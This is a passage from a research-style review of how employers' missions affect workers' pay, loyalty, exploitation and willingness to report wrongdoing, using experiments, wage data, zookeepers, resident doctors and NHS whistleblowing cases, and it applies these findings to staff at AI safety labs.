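In *Loyal workers are selectively and ironically targeted for exploitation* (2023), Matthew Stanley, Christopher B. Neck and Christopher P. Neck studied managers, who, unlike the general public, assign work. The managers (about 1,400, according to People Matters' *Dark side of loyalty*) read about John, a fictional employee whose company was short of money, and said how willing they would be to give him extra hours and responsibilities for no extra pay. They were more willing if they had read that John was loyal.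 Letters recommending John for his loyalty also made him a more attractive choice for unpaid tasks than letters praising his honesty or fairness.

The managers assumed that loyal people are ready to make sacrifices for their company. Employees can also earn a reputation for loyalty by agreeing to unpaid work. Managers rated John as more loyal when he was described as agreeing to it than when he was described as refusing the same workload, though about equally honest and fair. Stanley told the World Economic Forum (2023) that this is "a vicious cycle", because the reputation makes John more likely to be chosen for unpaid work next time.

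Of the studies of onlookers and managers, this comes closest to measuring how objecting harms the person who objects. Refusing made John look less loyal than agreeing would have, but it did not make him look dishonest. At a lab with a safety mission, a researcher who turns down weekend work could similarly look less committed to safety, and her colleagues might then take her less seriously when she raises a safety concern.

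*The dark side of generosity* (Stanley, Neck and Neck, 2023) found that managers also take unfair advantage of employees known to be generous. But Hedrih (2024) points out in *Managers tend to target loyal workers for exploitation, study finds* that the loyalty studies used short, one-off, hypothetical situations. A real manager has to keep working with an employee and may lose them to a competitor. In an article from Duke University, Stanley warned against concluding that loyalty is bad for workers, since people admire loyal colleagues and often reward them.

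### What workers accept for themselves

John was fictional, so his unpaid work was hypothetical. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, instead studied people applying for real jobs who did not know they were in an experiment.

In the first of two experiments, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Workers applied for a one-minute job interpreting an image. While they waited to hear whether they were eligible, some of them read a message about the company's charitable giving. In one version, the company said it had given 1% of its profit to five charities. In another, it promised to give a charity 10 cents once the worker finished the task.

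Each worker then marked every payment from 0 to 30 cents that she would accept. The company offered a randomly chosen amount, and she got the job only if she had marked it. This method gives workers a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a worker would do the job for 10 cents but claims that she needs at least 15. Her claim can't raise the offer, because the offer is random, but she loses the job if the offer is 12 cents.

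Among the 434 workers in the final sample, the minimum they would accept averaged 15.8 cents without the charity message and 14.0 cents with it, or 11% less. The difference was only marginally significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large slightly more than one time in twenty. Workers who had both volunteered and given to charity in the previous year asked for about 1.8 cents less than the others, which was also marginally significant. So the cause seems to have lowered what people would accept, and the kind of people it might attract already asked for less, by about the same amount.

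Nearly all of the message's effect came from workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. They asked for 6.9 cents more than other workers without the message, but less than 1 cent more with it. If the same were true of AI researchers, a mission would save a lab the most money on the researchers who would otherwise be the most expensive. But this result comes from roughly a quarter of the sample, and Burbano's second experiment found no clear equivalent.

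In that experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a website where freelancers bid for work. It told some applicants that it wanted to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment" and hoped they would support it in this. Those applicants bid $73.10 on average and the others $130.59, so the message lowered bids by 44%.

The true effect is probably smaller. Only 79 people applied, and a few of those who had not seen the message made very high bids. When Burbano removed the highest and lowest 2% of bids and controlled for differences between the applicants, the gap shrank to about $33. Another way of removing extreme bids reduced it to $28, which was only marginally significant. The message also promised customers an excellent service, and Burbano could not separate the effect of that promise from the effect of the rest of the message. Still,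 the start-up got lower bids by stating an intention to do good, without claiming to have done any yet.

Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggests why. Those who took the charity programme as a sign that the company treated its workers well had asked for 3.9 cents less than those who did not. Once Burbano controlled for this, whether the programme had made them feel good made little difference to how much they asked for. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the workers may have accepted less because they expected a trustworthy employer. In Besley and Ghatak's bonus formula, by contrast, a believer accepts less because the mission's success satisfies her. If a lab's staff accept less pay because its mission leads them to expect good treatment, and the lab then treats them badly, they have given up pay for treatment they never receive.

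A cause can also lead people to do more work. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that a message about charitable giving made gig workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who already cared about helping others. The message made workers feel closer to the employer, and this effect was greater among those who had felt distant before. That suggests a smaller effect on people who already identify strongly with their company, as many lab staff may. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, studied about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers and found that they were more likely to take part in labeling medical images when the description made the same task sound more meaningful.

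Another experiment compared the appeal of a good cause with that of higher pay. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes how Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-collection company and hired 170 part-time workers in 12 US cities. People who enquired about the job received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour, and some of the emails also said that the work would benefit underprivileged children. Mentioning the children raised interest in the job by 26%, while offering the higher wage, which was 36% more, raised it by 33%.

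### When a cause leads to worse work

A good cause can make workers more accommodating, but List and Momeni (2017) found in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* that it can also make some of them cheat. This gives employers a reason not to talk about it constantly.

An earlier version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021) reports an experiment with more than 3,000 Mechanical Turk workers hired to transcribe images. They received part of their wage in advance, so they could easily cheat by taking the money and leaving, or by reporting that a readable image was unreadable. Workers who read that the company would donate to the education work of UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, were 20% more likely to cheat than workers who had not heard about a donation. When the company described the donation as made on the workers' behalf, the number of cheaters was 30%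 higher. The published version has a smaller sample, of more than 1,500 workers, and reports an overall increase of 24%.

These percentages are relative. If 10 in every 100 workers would have cheated anyway, a 20% increase means 12 do. Most people's honesty did not depend on the donation.

List and Momeni attribute the result to moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel entitled to do something bad. A worker who feels she has helped UNICEF may worry less about cheating the company. In a second experiment, List and Momeni moved part of the wage into the donation. Cheating rose by 25% when they moved 5% of the wage and by 53% when they moved 29%. Licensing is a less convincing explanation here, because workers may also cheat an employer who pays them less.

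Workers may also react badly if they suspect that the employer is using the cause to get more out of them. Cassar and Meier (2017) argue in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* that workers treat an employer's good deeds as evidence about what kind of employer it is. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers asked about 3,000 temporary workers to write three slogans for a company's website and then invited them to write three more. Without a donation, 61% wrote the second set, compared with 52% when the company offered a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The share fell further when the donation depended on the extra slogans.

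This contradicts Burbano's finding that gig workers do more when they hear that the company gives to charity. The results may differ because of how obviously the company wanted something in return. A manager who mentions the mission only when asking staff to work another weekend is in much the same position as the company that tied its donation to workers writing extra slogans.

A larger sacrifice for the cause can put people off too. In *When Too Good Is Too Much*, Reggiani and Rilke (2020) varied how much of the pay for a task went to a social cause rather than the worker. Among 944 gig workers, willingness to take the job and productivity both fell when a large part of the pay went to the cause.

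None of this bad work is dissent. A worker who marks a readable image as unreadable hides her behaviour from the employer, and one who declines to write more slogans doesn't say why. Licensing could still matter for safety, because someone who believes she is protecting humanity may feel entitled to skip a tedious check. However, nobody's safety depended on the work in these experiments.

### How far the results reach

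The best-supported claim is that a worker's good motives make poor treatment look acceptable to other people. Kim and colleagues found this effect in several kinds of job, and research on loyal employees found something similar among managers, but the Kent experiment is a serious exception. There is much less evidence that people come to see their own bad treatment as fair. People in Burbano's research asked for less money, but the jobs were short and ordinary, and the workers set their own prices.

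Lab employees may be more or less willing to accept bad treatment themselves than onlookers are to judge it acceptable. An employee feels her own tiredness and may object to a demand that her manager considers reasonable. But someone who has given up another career to join a lab has a reason to persuade herself that the lab is good, while onlookers have no such reason to think well of John's company.

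The causes in these experiments are also much smaller than human survival. Committing 1% of a company's profit to a cause lowered wage demands by 11%, but the experiments compare a modest cause with none, so they don't show that preventing a catastrophe would lower demands far more. Reggiani and Rilke's results show that asking people to give up more for a cause can reduce their willingness to work. None of the participants heard the race argument, which gives lab staff a reason to fear the consequences of saying no.

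Another difference is that a lab employee may spend years among people who share her beliefs, while a Mechanical Turk worker can forget an employer within minutes. Studies of people with a long-standing calling, such as the zookeepers that *Meaningful Work, Well-Being, and Health* discusses, come closer to the lab employee's situation, but researchers cannot assign a calling at random.

The largest gap in these experiments is dissent. They measure approval, wage demands, extra work and cheating. Stanley and colleagues asked what managers think of an employee who refuses unpaid work, but none of the studies gave workers a fault to report and recorded whether they reported it.

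### What an experiment on lab staff would have to vary

A useful experiment would give AI lab employees short descriptions of events at a lab like their own and change one detail at a time.

| Detail to change | Versions | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a request | Safety, revenue or no reason | Does mission framing make staff more willing to agree? |
| Size of the danger | A faulty product or a catastrophe | Do higher stakes strengthen the effect? |
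| The rival | Close behind and careless, or willing to wait | Does the race argument keep people quiet? |
| What goes wrong | An unpaid weekend or a skipped safety test | Do staff tolerate harm to themselves but not to the mission? |
| Who is affected | The respondent or a colleague | Do people judge their own treatment differently? |

The first and fourth details matter most because Packer's model implies that committed staff could accept the lost weekend and still object to the skipped test. An experiment that covered only lost weekends would miss their objections to skipped tests and make them look submissive.

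Sample size would be a problem. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16/d² people in each, where d is the expected difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. A small effect of d = 0.2 needs about 400 people per group. Testing whether a safety reason has a different effect on the two kinds of fault takes four groups, and detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two effects takes about 800 people in each, or 3,200 in total. Researchers would probably have to recruit from several labs. Showing each person several descriptions would reduce the number of people needed, but staff might then notice what was changing and give the answers they thought they should.

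Researchers should ask respondents how fair the treatment is, how much pay they would want for it, and whether they would agree to it, object to a manager or go to someone outside the company. Since people may overestimate their courage, the study could end with a real choice, such as an offer to pass an anonymous safety concern to the lab's board.

Someone other than the employer would need to run the study, because staff who fear retaliation are unlikely to tell their company that they would report it. The researchers could not assign shares at random, but they could ask how much of each person's wealth depends on the lab. Otherwise, they might conclude that staff stay silent because of the mission when money is the larger reason.

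## Pay and sacrifice in nonprofits, start-ups, zoos and hospitals

The workers in Burbano's experiments accepted less money for jobs that lasted minutes or days. Wage records can show whether people accept less for years, in jobs that pay their rent. But nobody assigned those jobs at random, so the records can't easily show why one employer's staff earn less than another's.

### Measuring a mission pay gap

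Average wages can be misleading about whether nonprofit workers earn more or less than similar workers at for-profit companies. In US household surveys from 1994 to 2022, nonprofit workers earned 5% to 13% more per hour on average than for-profit workers. *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (2024), an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, suggests that this is largely because nonprofit workers are older and better educated. In recent years, they averaged 15.5 years of education, while for-profit workers averaged 13.8. Compared with for-profit workers who had similar education, experience, occupations and locations, nonprofit workers earned 4% to 7% less.

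Such comparisons usually rely on a regression of this form:

ln(wage) = β × mission + controls + error

Here "mission" is 1 if the employer has a mission and 0 if it doesn't, and the controls are variables such as schooling and occupation. β is the estimated pay gap, so a β of −0.05 means a mission goes with about 5% lower pay. If mission-driven employers attract people who would earn less anywhere, for reasons the survey didn't record, β wrongly includes that difference too.

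Economists can partly solve this problem by comparing what the same person earns at a nonprofit and at a company when they change jobs. This removes the effect of any trait that stays constant. But it leaves out people who never switch, who may be the ones who believe most strongly in the mission.

Lower pay may also come with shorter hours, a better pension or less risk of dismissal, in which case it isn't a sacrifice for the cause. About 21% of US nonprofit workers usually work under 35 hours a week, compared with 18% at for-profit companies, so a gap in yearly earnings partly reflects hours. The evidence on benefits is mixed. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016), in *Compensation and Intrinsic Motivation in Nonprofit and For-Profit Organizations*, found that Californian nonprofits paid less but more often offered training and benefits. But *Funding the Future* (2025) describes retirement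 benefits at US nonprofits as uneven and often worse than those elsewhere.

### Nonprofits

Economists use the term "labour donation" for the wages that people give up to work for a cause. But workers' willingness to donate doesn't always lower wages. Suppose a charity needs ten accountants, and only six suitable ones care about its work. It must offer the market salary to get the other four, and will probably pay all ten the same. Nonprofits may pay more than companies, since managers who can't keep the profits have less reason to hold wages down.

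Early studies found some large pay gaps. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) reports that Burton Weisbrod estimated a 20% nonprofit pay penalty in law in 1983, and that Anne Preston found gaps of 0 to 32% in 1989. Later studies often found little or no gap. In 2001, Laura Leete found that nonprofit workers earned only 0.1% less after controlling for observable differences. Ruhm and Borkoski found that weekly wages were 11% lower in nonprofit jobs, but only because so many of these jobs are in low-paying industries. When they followed people who switched sectors, they estimated a penalty of 2% to 4%. *Nonprofit Wages* (Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston, 2017) found no substantial penalty among people who switched.

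Johnston and Johnston used better data than most earlier studies. Their tax records covered Florida's whole workforce from 2003 to 2012, including about 159,000 moves between for-profit and nonprofit employers. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5% less on average, but about four-fifths of this gap arose because nonprofits employed people who earned less wherever they worked. The same person earned only about 1% less at a nonprofit than at a for-profit employer.

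This average hides large differences between industries:

| Type of nonprofit | Pay compared with for-profit work |
|---|---|
| Legal services | 13% lower |
| Religious organisations | 10% lower |
| Civic organisations | 5% lower |
| Insurers | 4% lower |
| Social advocacy groups | 2% lower |
| Hospitals and nursing homes | No difference |
| Outpatient healthcare | 4% higher |
| Childcare centres | 5% higher |

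The pay gap is largest in some of the organisations with the most obvious cause, as the labour donation theory predicts. But the theory doesn't explain why advocacy groups, whose cause is just as obvious, pay almost as much as companies. The average gap also depends on the years studied. The nonprofit pay penalty was 6.5% in 2005, vanished by 2008 and became a premium of 2% to 3% from 2009 to 2012, perhaps because nonprofits could draw on savings during the recession.

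Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from the kind of people nonprofits employ. *Employees in the US Nonprofit Sector* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that covers nearly every worker in the country, reports that nonprofit workers earn 12% less and that most of the difference comes from the employer. It splits each person's pay into a part that she takes from job to job and a part that depends on where she works. The Florida research covered one state and left out job spells shorter than a year and a half, which may explain some of the disagreement. On current evidence, the average penalty in the United States could be anywhere from about 1% to about 10%.

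Nonprofit status is also a poor measure of mission. Hospitals and universities employ a large share of nonprofit workers, and they compete for staff with ordinary businesses. George Mason University (2026) found that the average nonprofit employee earned 97% as much as the average for-profit employee in 2022. Excluding hospitals and higher education, nonprofit wages were 14% lower, according to the university's announcement of the report. Many people also don't know that they work for a nonprofit, so its status can't be why they accept lower pay. In Florida, 72% of healthcare workers were at nonprofit hospitals according to tax records, but only 43% said in a survey that they worked for a nonprofit.

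### Sustainable firms in Sweden

AI labs are mostly for-profit companies with a stated purpose, so research on companies with a good reputation may be more relevant than research on charities. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) studied whether Swedes earn less in industries that people consider good for the environment.

Krueger and colleagues asked 300 people, mostly from Europe, to rate how sustainable 95 industries were. Water supply and metal recycling came near the top, and oil extraction and coal mining near the bottom. They then matched the ratings with records of private-sector workers from 2001 to 2017 and compared people in the same occupation and year, such as an accountant at a recycling firm and one at an oil company. For men, they could also control for ability, because the Swedish military had tested conscripts' reasoning and interviewed them about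 traits such as persistence.

Workers in the most sustainable fifth of industries earned about 8% less than similar workers elsewhere. The gap was about 13% in occupations that exist in almost every industry, so a lack of other options is less likely to explain it. The difference was about 5% when the same person moved between more and less sustainable industries. It was also 5% among people whose employer was about to lay off at least 30% of its staff, who were less likely to have chosen when to move.

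Krueger and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap:

- **Shorter hours:** Full-time workers in sustainable industries were less likely than others to work under 40 hours a week.
- **Better careers:** The gap was between 7% and 10% at every age they checked from 30 to 55. It narrowed the longer people stayed with one employer, but was still about 4% after ten years.
- **Safer jobs:** The risk of losing a job was higher in sustainable industries.

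Comparisons between companies in the same industry gave a similar result. Workers at the company with the best environmental rating in its industry earned about 4% less than their peers. Pay was also about 1.5% higher in years when bad news damaged a company's reputation. This is the closest wage evidence on what happens when an employer fails to live up to its cause. If staff accept lower pay because a company has a good reputation, it may have to pay them more once it loses that reputation. However, the bad news included labour and governance scandals as well as pollution, and the extra pay may have been for dealing with the crisis.

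Krueger and colleagues observed wages, not workers' reasons, so these findings don't prove that workers knowingly gave up pay for the environment. Still, any other explanation would have to account for the wage gaps between and within industries, and for the change in wages when people move.

In Sweden, workers near the bottom of the wage distribution gave up about 16% of their pay, while those near the top gave up 3%. Florida's nonprofits showed the reverse. They paid low earners slightly more than for-profit employers did, but paid people who earned more than 95% of workers about 10% less. Johnston and Johnston suggest that top managers may accept less in return for influence over the organisation, or that boards may hold pay down because they fear the fines the US tax authority imposes for "unreasonable" pay at nonprofits. Those fines don't apply to a for-profit company, so the Swedish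 pattern may be a better guide to how much a mission lowers pay for highly paid AI researchers.

### Start-ups

People often say that start-up employees accept low pay because they believe in the company or expect it to make them rich. Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?*, used Danish records to track start-up employees' earnings over ten years. They defined a start-up as a company no more than four years old, and excluded founders and other part-owners.

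People hired by start-ups earned about 17% less, or roughly $58,000 in total, over the following decade than people hired by older firms. About half of this gap arose because start-ups hired people who would have earned less anyway. The researchers matched each start-up employee with two people who had joined large, established firms in the same year and had the same sex, age, education and previous occupation, and almost the same previous earnings. In this comparison, the gap was about 8%, or $27,000.

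Nearly all of the remaining loss fell on people who joined when the start-up had fewer than 50 employees. Those who joined larger start-ups earned about 2% more than their matches. The early employees lost money mainly because small start-ups often fail and leave their staff unemployed. When they found new jobs, they tended to join other small firms, which also pay less. Only about 3% of early employees stayed at a start-up that grew large, and they earned just 2% more than people who stayed at established firms.

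This looks more like the cost of insecure work than a donation to a cause. An earlier paper, *Do Start-ups Pay Less?* (Burton, Dahl and Sorenson, 2018), found that younger firms paid more than older ones of the same size, so a large AI lab is unlikely to pay less just because it is new. The Danish figures also leave out shares, which Danish companies rarely gave staff but which can be worth a great deal at a lab.

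Sorenson and colleagues suggest that early employees may enjoy the work enough to accept lower pay, may have no better offer, or may misjudge their prospects. News coverage favours the few who became rich, and the losses build up over many years. If employees misjudge their prospects, their low pay doesn't show how much pay they would knowingly give up.

### Zookeepers

Bunderson and Thompson proposed that employers can owe staff the pursuit of a cause. They later studied zookeepers to find out what workers think they owe their employer and what they expect in return, which wage records can't show. Zookeepers suit the question because their pay is low and their work is dirty and sometimes dangerous, so money alone is unlikely to explain why they do it.

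Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, began by interviewing US zookeepers about what their work meant to them. Many described it as a calling. Their idea of a calling was closer to the Protestant reformers' idea of a place in the world that a person has a duty to fill than to the fulfilling work described in much modern career advice. A keeper who feels that she was made to look after animals may think it wrong to leave, even for better pay.

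Bunderson and Thompson then tested hypotheses from the interviews in a survey of keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. The abstract, which Peter (2011) reprinted on a blog for zoo staff, describes a calling as "binding and ennobling". Keepers with a stronger sense of calling identified more with their occupation and found more meaning in it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort for it. BYU News, published by Thompson's university, adds that these keepers were more satisfied with their work.

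They also held their zoo to a higher standard. A keeper might therefore accept low wages for years but be furious about a neglected enclosure, much as Packer's model predicts for committed group members.

The survey is limited evidence for this. It measured keepers' beliefs and their willingness to make sacrifices, and a keeper who has already accepted low pay may come to describe her job as a calling to justify having accepted it. Holding a zoo to a high standard also doesn't necessarily mean complaining to its director, and the director has little reason to listen to a keeper who would never leave.

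Zookeepers' skills are also of little use outside zoos and similar places, so even keepers who wanted to leave might struggle to find comparable work. AI researchers have many more potential employers, so their sense of duty may lengthen their hours more than it lowers their wages.

### Resident doctors

Newly qualified doctors in the United States train for a specialty by working in a hospital for several years as residents. Senior doctors have long defended residents' very long hours as part of learning to put patients first. But residents have little choice, so it is hard to tell how much of their sacrifice comes from vocation.

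Most residents get their jobs through the National Resident Matching Program, known as the Match. Applicants and hospitals rank each other, and an algorithm pairs them. The pairing is binding, and an applicant never has two offers at once, so she can't use one to negotiate a higher salary from the other.

In 2002, three doctors sued the organisations behind the Match and several hospitals, arguing that the Match and the hospitals' sharing of salary data kept pay down. In 2004, Congress used a clause in a pensions law to declare that running or joining the Match does not break antitrust law, and to stop plaintiffs from using the Match as evidence of a conspiracy. A court dismissed the case later that year.

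However, abolishing the Match might not raise pay much. The economist Nikhil Agarwal estimated in *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (2015) that even in a competitive market, residents would earn at least $23,000 a year less than their work was worth, because places at good hospitals are limited and residents would accept lower pay to train there. On this account, much of the pay they give up is in effect tuition, which many of them recover later as well-paid specialists.

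Residents' pay looks even lower by the hour. A resident who earned $70,000 and worked 80 hours a week for 50 weeks would make $17.50 an hour. The body that accredits US residency programmes has limited residents to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, since 2003. In 2011 it limited first-year residents to 16 hours in a row, but in 2017 it again allowed them to work 24, plus up to four more for handing over patients.

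Randomised trials influenced that reversal. The FIRST trial, which Karl Bilimoria and colleagues published in 2016, assigned 117 surgical training programmes either to the existing shift limits or to more flexible ones. About 9% of patients in each group died or had serious complications. Residents with flexible shifts were happier with the continuity of care, but were more likely to say their hours harmed their lives outside work. The iCOMPARE trial later found no meaningful increase in patient deaths when internal medicine programmes relaxed their limits.

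These trials compared ways of dividing the same 80-hour week into shifts, so they don't show that residents' long hours are harmless. In a smaller trial that Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published in 2004, first-year residents in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule than on one with shorter shifts and fewer hours. But in a later trial by Landrigan's group, in children's intensive care, errors rose when hospitals removed the longest shifts, possibly because each resident then had more patients. So shorter shifts are not enough to make care safer if the hospital doesn't also hire more people.

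Residents have increasingly organised to change their conditions. US labour regulators ruled in 1999 that residents at private hospitals are employees with the right to form unions. The largest residents' union, the Committee of Interns and Residents, roughly doubled its membership in the early 2020s, to more than 30,000. When hundreds of doctors together ask for shorter hours, no single resident has to look disloyal, as the fictional John did when he refused unpaid work. Vocation evidently doesn't stop people from objecting to their hours and pay, but that isn't evidence that doctors report danger to patients.

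### When a calling raises pay

In *How Work Orientation Impacts Objective Career Outcomes via Managerial (Mis)perceptions*, Yuna Cho and Winnie Jiang found that people who see their work as a calling can be better paid and more often promoted than people who work mainly for the money. Cho and Jiang attribute this partly to managers, who take a sense of calling as a sign of commitment and good performance, even when the employee performs no better than her colleagues.

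This is compatible with the experiments in which managers gave John more unpaid work because he was loyal, since a manager may overload a devoted employee this month and promote her next year. The chance of promotion also gives employees a reason to appear devoted. A calling probably helps an employee's career less at a zoo, where many of her colleagues have one too, than at an ordinary company, where it makes her stand out. The same may be true at a lab with a safety mission.

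### Which gaps are voluntary exchanges

The best evidence of voluntary sacrifice comes from legal services and religious organisations. Workers there earned clearly less than they themselves did in for-profit jobs, and many had come from such jobs, so they knew roughly what they were giving up. The pay cut is also usually a gift, because a nonprofit can't pass the savings to shareholders.

The Swedish wage gap is about as well established, but it is harder to call a gift. Krueger and colleagues point out that a sustainable company can hire equally able people for less and so increase its cash flow. A worker may be content with that exchange if she values the company's reputation. But some of the pay she gives up may go to the company's owners, and the wage records don't show whether her sacrifice helps the environment.

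The survey shows that zookeepers are willing to make sacrifices, but it doesn't compare their pay with what they could earn elsewhere. Residents knowingly accept their terms, but they must do so to enter the profession. Their consent is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than that of a legal aid lawyer, who has other ways to practise.

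## Silence and whistleblowing in hospitals and charities

Resident doctors in the United States have formed unions to change their hours, but reporting danger to patients is harder. A doctor who does it gains little for herself and usually has to accuse a colleague or her employer. Hospitals and charities are good places to study whether believing in a cause makes such reporting easier or harder, because many of their staff chose the work to help people, and outside investigators have sometimes questioned them in detail about what they saw and whom they told. But investigators mostly go where something has already gone badly wrong, so their reports can show how silence happens but can't establish how common it is.

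### Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands lay in soiled sheets, waited in pain for medicine and sometimes could not reach their food or water. The hospital was part of the National Health Service (NHS), which runs most English hospitals through local organisations called trusts. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by the barrister Robert Francis, examined why nobody had stopped this sooner.

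Francis concluded that the trust "did not listen sufficiently to its patients and staff", according to Clinical Services Journal's *Mid Staffs report calls for culture change*. He said that its culture tolerated poor standards and that managers and leaders had disengaged from their responsibilities. He attributed this partly to the trust's focus on meeting national waiting-time targets, balancing its budget and becoming a foundation trust, which would give it more independence from central government.

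The government expected hospitals to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, told the inquiry that senior nurses had made staff falsify the records of patients who waited longer. She filed about a hundred reports of problems in the department. Colleagues threatened her, and she became afraid to walk to her car after a late shift.

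This explanation doesn't depend on the hospital having a mission. A parcel company with delivery targets and bullying supervisors might falsify its records for the same reasons. If people had disengaged, as Francis thought, they probably cared too little about the hospital's mission rather than too much. Managers may still have believed that a solvent and more independent hospital would eventually be better for patients. A lab's managers could similarly argue that revenue will eventually help its safety mission.

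The law firm Bevan Brittan's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Inquiry Report* (2013) explains that the trust had a whistleblowing policy but had serious difficulty putting it into practice. British law also protected staff who raised concerns, but Francis thought this would do little to reassure people who feared reprisals from colleagues or managers. A tribunal can compensate a nurse for losing her job, but it can't do much about colleagues who threaten her.

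### What NHS staff say about raising concerns

In 2014, the health secretary asked Francis to look at how the whole NHS treated staff who spoke up. More than 600 people described their experiences to his Freedom to Speak Up Review, and over 19,000 answered an online survey, according to pharmaphorum's *NHS ‘whistleblower’ report calls for change of culture*. An archived news story on News Sniffer, *NHS whistleblowers ignored, bullied and intimidated, inquiry finds*, reports that 30% felt unsafe after raising a concern, 18% did not trust the system and 15% feared victimisation. Rhodes (2015) writes in *Whistleblowers* that contributors often described a culture of fear, blame and scapegoating.

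People who had suffered for speaking up had more reason than others to contact the review, so these figures may make the NHS look worse than it was. The review also heard of many employers that supported staff who raised concerns. Managers complained that it was hard to tell people with genuine concerns from those trying to distract from their own poor performance.

More than 760,000 people answered the much larger annual NHS Staff Survey in autumn 2025, according to its *National Results*. The first two rows below come from Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published*, and the other two from the charity Patient Safety Learning.

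| What staff said in 2025 | Share who agreed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| They feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them | 60.3% | Down from 61.8% in a year |
| They are confident that the organisation would address such a concern | 47.6% | Down from 49.5% in a year |
| They would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | Roughly flat over five years |
| They are confident that the organisation would address concerns about unsafe practice | 55.5% | Roughly flat over five years |

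While 60.3% of staff feel safe to speak up, only 47.6% expect their organisation to act, so at least 12.7% feel safe but don't expect action. Better protection against retaliation would leave the main obstacle in place for these people, because someone who expects to be ignored has little reason to write a report, even if nobody will punish her for it.

Staff also find it easier to raise concerns about unsafe care than about other things. This is consistent with the idea that commitment to patients helps people speak up, and with Packer's finding that committed members dissent when they think about harm to the group's purpose. But staff may also find it easier because doctors and nurses have a professional duty to report danger and hospitals have forms for doing so, while few hospitals have a form for complaints about the chief executive's strategy.

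These questions don't measure whether loyalty to patients or to the NHS keeps people quiet. Other answers suggest more ordinary obstacles. Only 32.8% of staff said their organisation had enough people for them to do their jobs properly, and 31.5% felt burnt out, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025*. A nurse with too many patients may notice fewer problems and have no time to report the ones she sees. The National Guardian's Office, which promotes speaking up in the NHS, cites a review by Britain's equality regulator that found fear of losing one's job was a main reason for silence, particularly among people on insecure contracts. A cleaner on a zero-hours contract, which guarantees no work, has this reason to stay quiet whether she works in a hospital or an office block.

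### Doctors' warnings at the Countess of Chester

The staff surveys cover what people expect to happen if they speak up. At the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England, senior doctors spoke up, and managers resisted them for about a year.

Juries convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse on the hospital's neonatal unit, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. She maintains she is innocent, dozens of scientists have questioned the evidence, and the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice is considering her case. A public inquiry led by the judge Kathryn Thirlwall, which reported in September 2026, examined how the hospital handled the suspicions about Letby but did not re-examine the convictions. Thirlwall held that staff should have acted on suspicion alone, so her main criticisms of how managers responded don't depend on the outcome of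 Letby's case.

The doctors were slow to go outside the hospital. John Gibbs, one of the consultants (the most senior hospital doctors), told the inquiry that he understood a colleague had taken their suspicions to the medical director and the director of nursing in May 2016. Managers promised to consider the problem. Gibbs said the doctors should have bypassed them and gone to the police then, according to ITV's *Doctor ‘ashamed’ he failed to protect babies from harm, Letby inquiry told* (2024). In late June, two of a set of triplets died on successive days. A consultant then wrote in an email that only the police could investigate all of them, according to the BBC's *Hospital bosses ignored months of doctors' warnings about Lucy Letby*.

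The hospital moved Letby to office work in July 2016 but did not call the police until May 2017. Its risk register for that July described the danger as "potential damage to reputation", a lawyer told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024). Two consultants recalled an executive saying the same month that calling the police would harm the hospital's reputation and turn the unit into a crime scene, according to The Irish Times' *Doctors forced to apologise for raising alarm over Lucy Letby* (2023). In January 2017, after outside reviews found no evidence of a crime, the chief executive, Tony Chambers, told the consultants to "draw a line" under the matter and apologise to Letby. One doctor believed managers had treated the dispute as doctors against nurses, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Consultants’ concerns over Letby should have led to calling police*.

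Thirlwall found that Chambers had obstructed a police investigation for a year and that some babies would have survived if the hospital had acted earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies* (2026). Chambers denied obstructing the investigation. *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026) reports that Thirlwall also described a gulf between the hospital's leaders and its clinicians. The senior managers' lawyer told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) that the managers had never meant to create a culture of fear, but conceded that the consultants should have had more support.

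Concern for the babies seems to have made the consultants persist, but for a long time they argued their case only inside the hospital. Fear of harming a valuable organisation could explain that, but Gibbs gave the simpler reason that they were waiting for managers to decide. People in banks and armies also defer to a chain of command.

It is harder to tell whether the managers' concern for reputation came from the hospital's mission. A hospital that parents don't trust may lose patients who need it, so a manager can present reputation as part of the mission. But an organization with no patients to protect, such as a supermarket, would also be reluctant to have police on its premises. The published accounts of the dispute show that the executives were worried about the hospital's name and unconvinced by the doctors, but not that they reasoned from the good the hospital did.

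The board could have overruled the executives. One outside member challenged them and told the director of nursing that Letby might be a danger to patients even under supervision, but the other members accepted the executives' plan. *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, by the health policy expert Ham (2026), argues that Thirlwall should have criticised the board for this. Ham points out that outside members typically give a trust only three or four days a month and depend on its executives for information. A lab's directors or trustees may be in a similar position if they hear about a safety dispute only from the managers on one side of it.

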